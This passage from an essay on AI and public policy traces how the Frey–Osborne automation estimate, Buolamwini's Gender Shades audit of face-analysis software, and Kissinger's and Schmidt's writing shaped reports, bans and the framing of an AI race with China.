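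No American regulator followed, but Hillary Clinton took such warnings seriously. In *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of her 2016 presidential campaign, she quotes Musk's claim that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". She writes that she came home from each visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at an Iowa town hall. She never raised the subject in her campaign, and wondered afterwards whether she should have.

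### Where the 47 percent came from

The warning about jobs concerned a more familiar danger. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that computers were improving so fast that they would make society richer while leaving many workers behind. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, went further in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). He expected machines to replace professionals as well as factory workers, and he proposed a guaranteed basic income because he feared that people without wages could no longer buy what the machines made.

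The number that everyone remembers came from neither book. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had published it in 2013, in a working paper called *The Future of Employment*. They estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and they worked it out as follows:

1. They took 702 occupations from a US government database that describes what each job involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 of these by hand and labelled each as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most sure about.
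3. They picked nine features from the database that measured things machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine features. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
5. They added up the workers in every occupation with a probability above 0.7 and divided by total employment.

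The 47 percent figure depends on human judgements about 70 occupations, which a program extended to 632 others. It was an estimate of what would be technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, the cost of the machines, the law and the new jobs that appear.

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, worked out how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then estimated a probability for each worker instead of each occupation. Many people in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk spent part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with customers. Using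 the same threshold of 70 percent, they found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk.

The estimates of 47 percent and 9 percent differ mostly because of how the jobs were counted, not because of a disagreement about technology. The OECD team adopted Frey and Osborne's view of what machines could do, so if the labels for the 70 occupations were wrong, both estimates are less reliable.

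White House economists illustrated the OECD's point when they estimated how many jobs driverless vehicles threatened. School bus drivers also look after children, so the economists counted only 30 to 40 percent of school bus driving jobs as threatened, compared with 80 to 100 percent of heavy lorry driving jobs. Across all driving jobs, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million were threatened.

### The White House report on jobs

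That estimate appeared in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published on 20 December 2016. The report gave both figures, saying that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs at risk over the following ten to twenty years ran "from 9 to 47 percent". For context, it added that closing or shrinking businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

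The officials described the research fairly accurately but left out the classifier. They wrote that Frey and Osborne had "asked a panel of experts on AI to classify occupations", which made it sound as if experts had judged every job in the economy. The officials then calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, but only 4 percent of jobs paying more than $40, and inequality became their main worry.

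The books left only a small trace in the White House report. The officials listed *The Second Machine Age* among their references and quoted a magazine interview with McAfee, but they did not list *Rise of the Robots*. Most of their other references were to academic economics and official statistics, and Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had given a speech on AI and jobs that July. The White House could easily have produced the same report if neither book had existed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee more likely helped make the subject respectable, a kind of influence that Carol Weiss described and that is very hard to prove.

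The officials' remedies were also familiar. They proposed better schools, more training, stronger unemployment insurance and higher taxes on capital, several of which Obama had already put forward for other reasons. They admitted that most of these strategies "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". In October, the science advisers had reasoned in almost the same way about superintelligence, finding that the right policies were the ones they already favoured. That conclusion led the advisers to move on from superintelligence, although similar reasoning about automation led to a long report in December.

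I think job loss got more attention from government than superintelligence mostly because government was already equipped to deal with it. The White House had a council of economists who knew how to study job loss, several departments had programmes they wanted to expand, and voters were worried. In John Kingdon's terms, the policies already existed and could be attached to a new problem. No department was responsible for superintelligence, no remedy had been tested, and the leading scientific society was telling officials not to take it seriously.

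Even so, officials adopted the warning about jobs in a report without acting on it. The report came out a month before Obama left office and described the problem as one for the next administration. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years.

### The forecast against the data

The United States had over 20 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than in 2013, and unemployment was a little above 4 percent. By 2026, the country had not lost anything close to 47 percent of its jobs, or even 9 percent. This doesn't strictly refute Frey and Osborne, because they were estimating what machines could do, and the two decades after their paper don't end until 2033. But the many people who read "at high risk" as a forecast of unemployment have been wrong so far.

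The prediction about who would suffer looks less accurate. The White House economists expected automation to hit low-paid and less educated workers, and thought that jobs requiring creativity and general knowledge would thrive because AI was bad at both. The systems that companies have released since 2022 are good at writing, programming and answering questions, work done mostly by people with degrees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records that Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues released in August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole that autumn. Both findings could be right, because young workers in a few occupations make up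 a small part of the total.

The economists did better on one detail, predicting that automation would affect drivers sooner than house cleaners because finding the way to a destination is a much more clearly defined task than cleaning a house. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, while people still do nearly all house cleaning.

### Westminster and Oxford's claims

The British Parliament also heard both warnings. Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing of its inquiry into robotics and AI, on 24 May 2016, with Musk's remark about summoning a demon. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that Nick Jennings, a witness from the Royal Society, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Five weeks later the MPs heard from Michael Osborne, co-author of the 47 percent estimate.

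The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day as the White House's report. The MPs quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". But their main proposal on ethics responded to concerns about biased software, unexplained decisions and the difficulty of checking that a system works as intended. They wrote that "a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence should be established" to set out principles and advise the government. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted Tania Mathias, then the acting chair, as saying it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". The MPs found "no consensus" on jobs and asked for better training in digital skills.

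The University of Oxford has claimed some of the credit for the proposed commission in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a statement about the effects of its research that covers Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute from 2014 to 2020. British universities submit these statements to a national assessment that helps decide how much public money they get, so they have good reason to claim as much as they can. Documents support some of the claims in Oxford's statement much better than others.

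Oxford reports that *Superintelligence* has sold over 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. Its claim that the book "has reached over 7,000,000 people" is weaker evidence of readership. The only figures it gives that add up to this are 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on one website and 2.2 million on another, and some people will have watched the talk twice.

Oxford also states that testimony by one of the institute's researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt, "informed" the Commons committee's proposal for a commission. It dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, two months before the committee's first session, but probably means 24 May, the date listed for the institute's written evidence. Cotton-Barratt may well have influenced the MPs, but so may Jennings, who had recommended the Warnock Commission earlier in the same session as a model for handling a controversial technology.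 That commission led to Britain's regulator of embryo research. The MPs also had their own reason to look into AI, because the government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy. The government never created the standing commission.

The evidence of influence on the House of Lords is weaker. Bostrom testified to its committee on AI in October 2017, and the committee's 2018 report recommended "that the funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning be further expanded". Oxford presents this recommendation as following Bostrom's testimony, but that shows only the timing. Universities and technology companies had plenty of reasons unrelated to superintelligence to want more doctoral students. The Lords also wanted applicants for research money to "demonstrate an awareness" of how others might misuse their work. That is closer to the institute's interests,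 since its researchers had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, but the threat in this case comes from criminals or hostile states rather than from a machine that escapes control.

An informal parliamentary group quoted Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI governance. The quotation is evidence of influence, but of very little. Dafoe had said that AI was both a national and an international issue, and the group recommended looking at it at both levels.

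In these claims, Oxford does not credit Bostrom with influencing any act of the US government. It had every incentive to cite such an act if it could find one, so the omission is good evidence that *Superintelligence* had little direct effect on US policy before 2020.

Oxford's best evidence concerns a private funder, Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, said in 2016 that *Superintelligence* had helped convince him the risk was important, and one of its programme officers told Oxford by email that Bostrom's work had contributed directly to its decisions. No official in Washington or London had said anything comparable about the book.

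## How did a TED talk and an audit lead to limits on face recognition?

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure spread further than the books about automation, partly because officials could quote it. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), produced both a memorable story, which she told in a TED talk recorded in 2016, and a quotable number, which she published in February 2018. By the end of June 2020, several American cities had banned their own departments from using face recognition, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped or paused sales of it to police. Documents connect many of these events. But Buolamwini's number measured how often software misjudged people's gender, whereas the cities and companies were limiting software that identifies people.

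Programs that analyse faces do several different jobs:

- Detection means finding out whether a picture contains a face at all.
- Classification means sorting a face into a category, such as male or female.
- Verification means comparing two pictures to check that they show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks.
- Identification means comparing one picture with many others to find out who someone is, as police do when they look for a suspect.

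Strictly speaking, only verification and identification are face recognition. Buolamwini's talk was about a failure of detection, and her audit was about classification.

### The white mask

In *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, Buolamwini describes a mirror she built to project digital masks, such as a lion's face, onto her reflection. The software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. She had run into the same problem as an undergraduate, when she had to borrow her roommate's face to finish a robot that played peekaboo. In Hong Kong, a start-up's robot worked on every visitor except her, because its developers had downloaded the same software.

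She explained that programs learn what a face is from a set of examples. If most of the examples look alike, the program will tend to miss faces that look different. She called the result "the coded gaze". She then cited a Georgetown Law report that 117 million American adults were in face recognition networks that police could search without regulation, using programs nobody had audited for accuracy.

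Going from the program's failure to detect Buolamwini's face to a claim about police searches was a bigger step than it sounded, because a camera that can't detect a face can't match it to a suspect either. She later told Congress that going undetected could be seen as a benefit. But she had called the program "facial recognition software", so her audience could easily take its failure as evidence about police searches.

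In her talk, Joy Buolamwini called for more varied training examples, more diverse teams of programmers and audits of existing software, but not for a ban on face recognition. She also invited people to donate selfies and announced the Algorithmic Justice League, which she later represented in Washington.

### The audit of 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs came from IBM, the Chinese company Face++, and Microsoft. Timnit Gebru was then at Microsoft Research.

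The researchers first needed a more balanced set of photographs. In a test set that a US government agency had released, about 80 percent of the people had lighter skin, and only 4 percent were darker-skinned women. So the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, choosing countries where many members were women. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker".

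The programs guessed gender correctly 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. IBM's program misidentified the gender of 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. No program was wrong about more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could have caused this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and members with a wide range of skin tones. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman. They could not say exactly why the programs failed, because the companies had not described their training examples. Skin colour might matter less than face shapes or hairstyles that were rare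 in those examples. They left detection, verification and identification to future work.

### Testing the companies again

The researchers had sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each program got wrong.

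| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Their results for darker-skinned women were close to the other companies' results before the first audit, which suggests that naming a company made it improve. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. That makes the audit's effect on these products one of the better documented cases of influence since 2014, although it influenced companies, not governments.

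The size of the improvement depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test. It counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, while the auditors counted every answer.

IBM also followed the talk's advice and assembled a more varied set of faces, using photographs posted on Flickr without asking the people in them. By 2019 Buolamwini was telling Congress that companies needed rules on collecting faces, as well as more diverse collections.

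### Amazon's objection

Amazon was selling its face recognition program, Rekognition, to police. In January 2019 Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, objected to the audit. He said that guessing a person's gender and identifying that person are different tasks, so you can't judge how often a program makes mistakes in one by testing the other. He also said that the auditors had used an outdated version and that Amazon's own tests had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

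Wood was right that guessing gender and identifying a person are different tasks. The first of two replies in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) was that identification should be harder. A program that guesses gender has only two options, yet one program had been wrong 47 percent of the time for women with the darkest skin, hardly better than chance. A program searching for a suspect may have to choose among millions of faces. This is suggestive, but programs learn the two tasks separately, so a program that is bad at the easier task could still be good at the harder one.

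Her second reply was that classification is dangerous in itself. IBM had reportedly equipped New York's police with tools to search video for people by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Such tools could automate racial profiling even if they worked perfectly. She wanted Congress to regulate all facial analysis, not only identification.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, gave the best answer to Wood in December 2019. It had tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry's, on face recognition itself. In verification, the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate of false matches.

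A rate that is 100 times higher can still be low, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups when they searched a database. Amazon had not submitted its program, so the results didn't show whether Rekognition was biased. But they did show that the bias Buolamwini and Gebru had found in gender classification was also common in identification. People who had treated the gender figures as evidence about identification were therefore broadly right, although they couldn't have known about these results at the time.

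### What the House committee heard

Buolamwini testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 22 May 2019, seven months before NIST published its findings. The transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), shows that the meaning given to the audit's figures changed during the morning's hearing. In her opening statement, she carefully specified that the errors were "for the task of guessing a gender of a face".

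Then Representative Lacy Clay asked about false matches between members of Congress and police mug shots. After another witness answered, Buolamwini added that her group had also tested Amazon and found error rates of "over 30 percent for darker-skinned females". She did not repeat that these were errors in identifying gender. Clay asked whether Amazon had corrected the problem, then talked about people in prison for crimes they had not committed.

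Representative Ayanna Pressley said later that companies were selling police a technology that they knew "works only 30 percent of the time". Nobody had found this, and nobody corrected her. The most likely explanation is that she, or whoever briefed her, had turned an error rate of about 30 percent for one group into a success rate of 30 percent for everyone.

Cedric Alexander, a former police chief who doubted that a moratorium was the answer, had read about the audit in *The New York Times*. He correctly told the committee that the programs were more likely to "misidentify the gender of black women than white men". The European Commission also described the errors as mistakes about gender when it cited the audit in its white paper on AI in February 2020.

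Buolamwini also said that British police trials had false match rates of over 90 percent, but that was the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not of all the faces it scanned. Police still had good reason to distrust an alert, but most people who walked past the cameras never set one off.

### The talk and the audit compared

The talk gave Buolamwini an audience. Her written testimony cites its "over 1 million views" on the first page, and Stanford HAI's *Joy Buolamwini*, a biography, lists it with her appearances at the World Economic Forum and the United Nations and her seat on a technology panel convened by a vice-president of the European Commission. The talk was bringing her attention before the audit made news. TED Radio Hour (2018) featured her two weeks before the *Times* article. But nobody mentioned the talk during the House hearing, and there is no first-hand evidence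 that any official acted because of it.

The TED talk's language reached the committee. Buolamwini told the story of the white mask again, and Pressley asked her to explain "for the record" the phrase "coded gaze", which she had read in a newspaper. The story and the phrase may have made members more sympathetic, but they gave them nothing to put in a letter or a bill.

The audit, rather than the TED talk, led to limits on face recognition. In September 2018 Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that enforces employment law. Civil rights groups and Amazon's own shareholders used it in letters to companies. The House science committee invited Buolamwini to testify in June 2019. A talented speaker with a TED talk might have received some of these invitations anyway, but she could not have answered Amazon without the research.

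### Other reasons for the hearing

Congress was worried about face recognition before Buolamwini published anything. The same House committee had held a hearing in 2017, and its chairman, Elijah Cummings, later recalled witnesses saying that the technology misidentified women and minorities more often than white men. The witnesses could draw on the Georgetown report and a 2012 study of programs that police used. Cummings also had a personal reason to care. He represented Baltimore, where he had walked among the crowds after Freddie Gray died following his arrest in 2015, and he later learned that police had used face recognition to find and arrest protesters.

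The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) probably did more than the audit to interest individual members of Congress. In 2018 it used Amazon's face recognition program to compare photographs of every member with 25,000 mug shots. The program wrongly matched 28 of them, and about 40 percent of those were people of colour, who made up only about a fifth of Congress. The test cost about $12. Jimmy Gomez, one of the 28, gave first-hand evidence of the ACLU's influence when he told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that he "was not even paying attention to this technology" before the test. His office had since held nine meetings with Amazon.

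The ACLU's test also involved the right task, identifying people. Rekognition gives each pair of photographs a score, and the user chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent Amazon recommended for police. The higher setting would produce fewer false matches, but no law required police to use it.

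Two members did credit a book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whom Buolamwini had not cited. Zuboff argues that technology companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict it and sell the predictions. Stephen Lynch said the book "really changed the way I look at all of this", and Mark DeSaulnier thought he had recommended it to Lynch. Lynch concluded from it that a hearing on face recognition alone was "far too narrow".

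Republicans had a different worry, that a perfectly accurate system would be worse because nobody could hide from it. Jim Jordan acknowledged the racial errors but spent most of his time on how the FBI had obtained driving licence photographs from some 18 states without any elected official voting on it. Thomas Massie said he was also concerned about what happens when the programs "work 100 percent of the time".

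This disagreement affects the purpose of a moratorium. When Cummings asked how long one should last, Buolamwini said until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology had matured. Companies could meet that condition by improving their programs, but better programs could not satisfy an objection to surveillance itself. Buolamwini told another member that people's consent would still be necessary even if the bias disappeared. The audit's number was most useful to the argument about bias, which would weaken as the programs improved.

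### City bans and the companies' retreat

San Francisco's supervisors voted on 14 May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Buolamwini didn't testify until the hearing eight days later, so her testimony couldn't have influenced the vote, but the audit may have. The supervisors wrote that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. But the ban was part of a broader law on surveillance equipment, of a kind that the ACLU had been promoting across the country, and 13 places already had such laws. San Francisco might well have acted without the audit, though supporters of the ban would have had less evidence for the claim about racial injustice. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed similar bans that summer.

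Amazon kept selling Rekognition, and on the day of the hearing its shareholders rejected a proposal to stop sales to governments. The company changed its policy a year later, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM's chief executive wrote to Congress that IBM was leaving the general face recognition business. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law governing it.

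The protests explain why the companies acted when they did. The audits had been public for more than a year, and only the protests were new. IBM's letter was explicitly about racial justice and policing. The protests don't so easily explain why the companies gave up face recognition in particular. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, kept its partnerships with police, and Microsoft went on selling police other software. Face recognition was the product for which researchers had already published evidence of racial bias, company by company. This fits John Kingdon's account well, because the audits had defined a problem, activists had a remedy ready, and a political crisis opened a window for adopting it.

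The three companies also gave up little with this concession, because none was a leading supplier of face recognition to American police. Specialist firms such as NEC and Clearview AI continued to sell it.

### *Weapons of Math Destruction*

In her talk Buolamwini also recommended *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund. O'Neil warned about programs that score people for jobs, loans, insurance or prison sentences. She considered them most dangerous when they were secret, affected many people and did serious damage. Some also create the evidence that seems to confirm them. If a program sends more police to a poor district because of past arrests, the police will make more arrests there, and the program will send them back. O'Neil wanted independent audits to catch such problems. Buolamwini and Gebru cite her book in their first paragraph,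 and their audit is a good example of the kind she wanted.

People often mention the book alongside the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in April 2019. Their bill would have required large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, accuracy and risks to privacy, and to correct the problems they found. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it.

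The bill's remedy is similar to O'Neil's, but only that resemblance and the timing suggest that she influenced it. The sponsors had more recent examples to cite. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program because it marked down women's CVs, and in March 2019 the government accused Facebook of letting advertisers discriminate in housing. European law already required companies to assess risky uses of personal data. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors have reintroduced it several times.

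### Accuracy and bans in 2026

Face recognition has become much more accurate. In NIST's ongoing tests, the best algorithms find the right person among millions of good photographs more than 99 percent of the time. But accuracy still differs between groups in some systems that police use. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office released tests of the program that police used to search their national database. At a low setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04 percent of white people but 5.5 percent of Black people, and for nearly 10 percent of Black women.

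An accurate program can also give police a bad lead. Clare Garvie, who led the Georgetown research, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that New York detectives had once searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought he looked like a man suspected of stealing beer. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a false match. By early 2025, journalists had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, and most of the people arrested were Black. Buolamwini was right to warn about false arrests, although both biased software and careless police work contributed to them.

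The limits have lasted unevenly:

- San Francisco, Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, have kept their bans. Police in San Francisco have sometimes got round theirs by asking neighbouring forces to run a search.
- New Orleans and the state of Virginia adopted strict limits in 2020 and 2021, and both loosened them in 2022 as worries about crime grew.
- Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft has kept its policy on American police. Microsoft also decided in 2022 to withdraw the gender-guessing feature that the audit had tested.
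- IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system with face recognition for the British government. It said this was consistent with its promise, which covered only general-purpose products.
- The European Union has restricted police use of live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people.

Cummings told the hearing that he expected to produce legislation, and members of both parties agreed. He died that October. Pressley co-sponsored a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using face recognition, but it never came to a vote. Since 2025, federal immigration agents have been using face recognition on their phones to identify people in the street.

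## How did the idea of an AI race with China enter American policy?

Members of Congress were asking how American police might use AI, but defence officials were more worried about China's use of it. In July 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Within two years American officials were describing a race that the United States had to win. People often link this change with two popular works of 2018, Henry Kissinger's essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" and Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*. The defence secretary used Kissinger's essay to argue for entering a race, although the essay does not discuss one. Lee did write about a race and expected data to decide it, but chips have mattered more so far.

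### Machines that nobody understands

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) recalled that he had almost skipped a conference session on AI three years earlier. He stayed and heard about a program that was teaching itself the board game Go. The talk made him wonder whether people might end up like the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

He had three main concerns:

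- AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to be friendly and turned racist.
- AI may change how people think even when it does what they want. People play Go partly to learn things they can use elsewhere in life, but the program AlphaGo played only to win, and he thought this had changed the game.
- AI may reach the right answer and be unable to explain it. He asked what would become of human consciousness if societies could no longer interpret the world they lived in.

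The third worried him most. He treated machines turning on their makers as science fiction. He acknowledged his lack of technical knowledge, which sometimes showed. For instance, he wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", although AlphaGo's only objective was the one its makers had given it.

Kissinger wanted the president to consider a commission of "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision, above all by relating AI to humanistic traditions. He wrote that other countries had made AI a major national project and the United States had not, and he warned that it might soon be too late to start. He never mentioned China, but a reader already worried about it could find some support in that warning.

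### The memo to President Trump

In May 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent President Trump a four-paragraph memo asking for a national AI strategy and enclosed a copy of Kissinger's essay, according to The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?* (2018). Mattis argued that the United States was not keeping pace with the plans of China and other countries, quoted Kissinger, and called for a presidential commission. VentureBeat (2018) and MeriTalk repeated the *Times* report, so the story has only one source, though a good one, because the newspaper had seen the memo.

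Mattis wanted the commission to make the country a leader in defence and also in the broader "transformation of the human condition". Kissinger had used that phrase in complaining that he expected governments to investigate what AI could do for security and intelligence, and to neglect the transformation it had begun to produce. Mattis did ask for more than a defence plan, but he wanted the United States to lead a transformation that Kissinger had wanted it to understand.

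The memo is first-hand evidence that Mattis, a cabinet member, used the essay, and no one has found similar evidence for *Superintelligence*. The memo is much weaker evidence that the essay changed his mind. His argument rested on China's plan, and the White House had already named AI in its National Security Strategy of December 2017 (C4ISRNET, 2018). Mattis could also have learned Kissinger's views in other ways, since they had served together on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company. He seems to fit well with Carol Weiss's description of politicians who use research to support a position they already hold.

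Trump did not appoint the commission, but in February 2019, after Mattis had resigned, he signed an executive order on keeping American leadership in AI. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that the order did not mention China, while the strategy the Pentagon released a day later described a "destabilizing" Chinese threat.

### The commission that was already on its way

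Congress did create a commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). It is tempting to see this as Kissinger's idea put into practice, but the dates rule that out:

- On 20 March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the bill to create it, as ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) records.
- On 9 May Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a matching bill, which appears in LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018).
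- By 15 May the essay was online, because that day maxoki161 (2018), in *How the Enlightenment Ends by Henry Kissinger*, recommended it to readers of a personal blog.
- On 13 August Trump signed the annual defence act, which included the commission.

The essay could still have helped the proposal through Congress that summer, but nobody involved has said so. Stefanik gave her reason in March, in a statement quoted in EPIC's *House Bill Would Create Commission on AI* (2018), saying it was critical that the United States become "the global leader" in the technology. Ylli Bajraktari, who became the commission's director, later spoke at an event recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023). He said Congress had acted because technology executives had been warning that Washington was not organised for the competition and because China had a clear strategy, and he did not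 mention Kissinger.

The 15 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, along with scientists and former officials. They were not the thinkers Kissinger had in mind either. Two of them, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, had told Senator Cruz's hearing in 2016 that superintelligence posed no imminent threat. A press release in a court file from EPIC (2020), a privacy group that sued for the commission's records, describes the commission's main task as reviewing American competitiveness in AI.

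### Eric Schmidt's two roles

The chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. While he ran the commission, from 2019 to 2021, he was also writing *The Age of AI* (2021) with Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. Schmidt may also have had a part in the original essay. In the book's preface, the three recall that one of them was about to skip a conference session on AI until another urged him to reconsider. The first was plainly Kissinger, and the second almost certainly Schmidt.

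NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, opens with a letter from Schmidt and his vice-chairman, Robert Work, that quotes Kissinger on what they call the classic dilemma of statecraft. Leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know more. Schmidt and Work admitted that much about AI was still unknown, but they concluded that "big decisions need to be made now" and that "we must win the AI competition" with China. In 2018 Kissinger had treated ignorance about AI as a reason for philosophers and historians to study it, but Schmidt and Work quoted him to explain why the government couldn't wait.

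They quoted Kissinger accurately, and he was happy to write a book with one of them, Schmidt. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that the warning in Kissinger's essay about machines making bigger mistakes faster was "nowhere to be found" in the book. The reviewer thought Kissinger and his co-authors wanted people to accept decisions that no one could explain. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* described the book as a mixture of Schmidt's enthusiasm and Kissinger's "central European gloom".

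Some of the pessimism survived in Schmidt's writing about weapons. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, warned that an AI system flying an aircraft or choosing targets might follow a logic that was "inscrutable to an adversary". Fighting could then escalate faster than people could stop it. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China but also to talk to it about limits, and to seek a promise from other states, as the commission had recommended, that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision, although diplomats had many reasons to want this apart from Schmidt's work. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison called for American and Chinese talks on AI arms control in October 2023, a month before Kissinger died. *Genesis*, his book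 with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared a year later.

Schmidt attributes the commission's influence to what its staff did rather than to its report. At the FDD event he wondered whether anyone had read all 760 pages. He had learned from a friend's doctoral research that most commissions fail because people admire the report and then do nothing. So his staff drafted the laws themselves, and he said about two-thirds of their text ended up in the annual defence acts. Former staff also took government jobs, where, he said, "they are your emissaries". Peter Haas made a very similar point when he wrote that ideas need carriers. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security.

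When the commission closed, Schmidt paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine, traces the idea for the project to a study group that Kissinger ran for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reports that Schmidt also convened a group in 2020 to prepare China policy for the next administration.

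Critics pointed out that Eric Schmidt stood to gain. In 2022 he and Work published an article on restoring America's military lead through AI in *The Atlantic*, which had also carried Kissinger's essay. According to Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022), the magazine didn't tell readers that both men had financial stakes in the competition they were urging. Those stakes don't make them wrong about China, but Schmidt chaired the official inquiry, wrote the popular book, financed the lobbying that followed and also invested in the industry.

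### Kai-Fu Lee's bet on data

Kissinger, Schmidt and Lee all traced their interest in AI to the game of Go. Lee had run Google's business in China before becoming an investor there. In *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, he described AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race.

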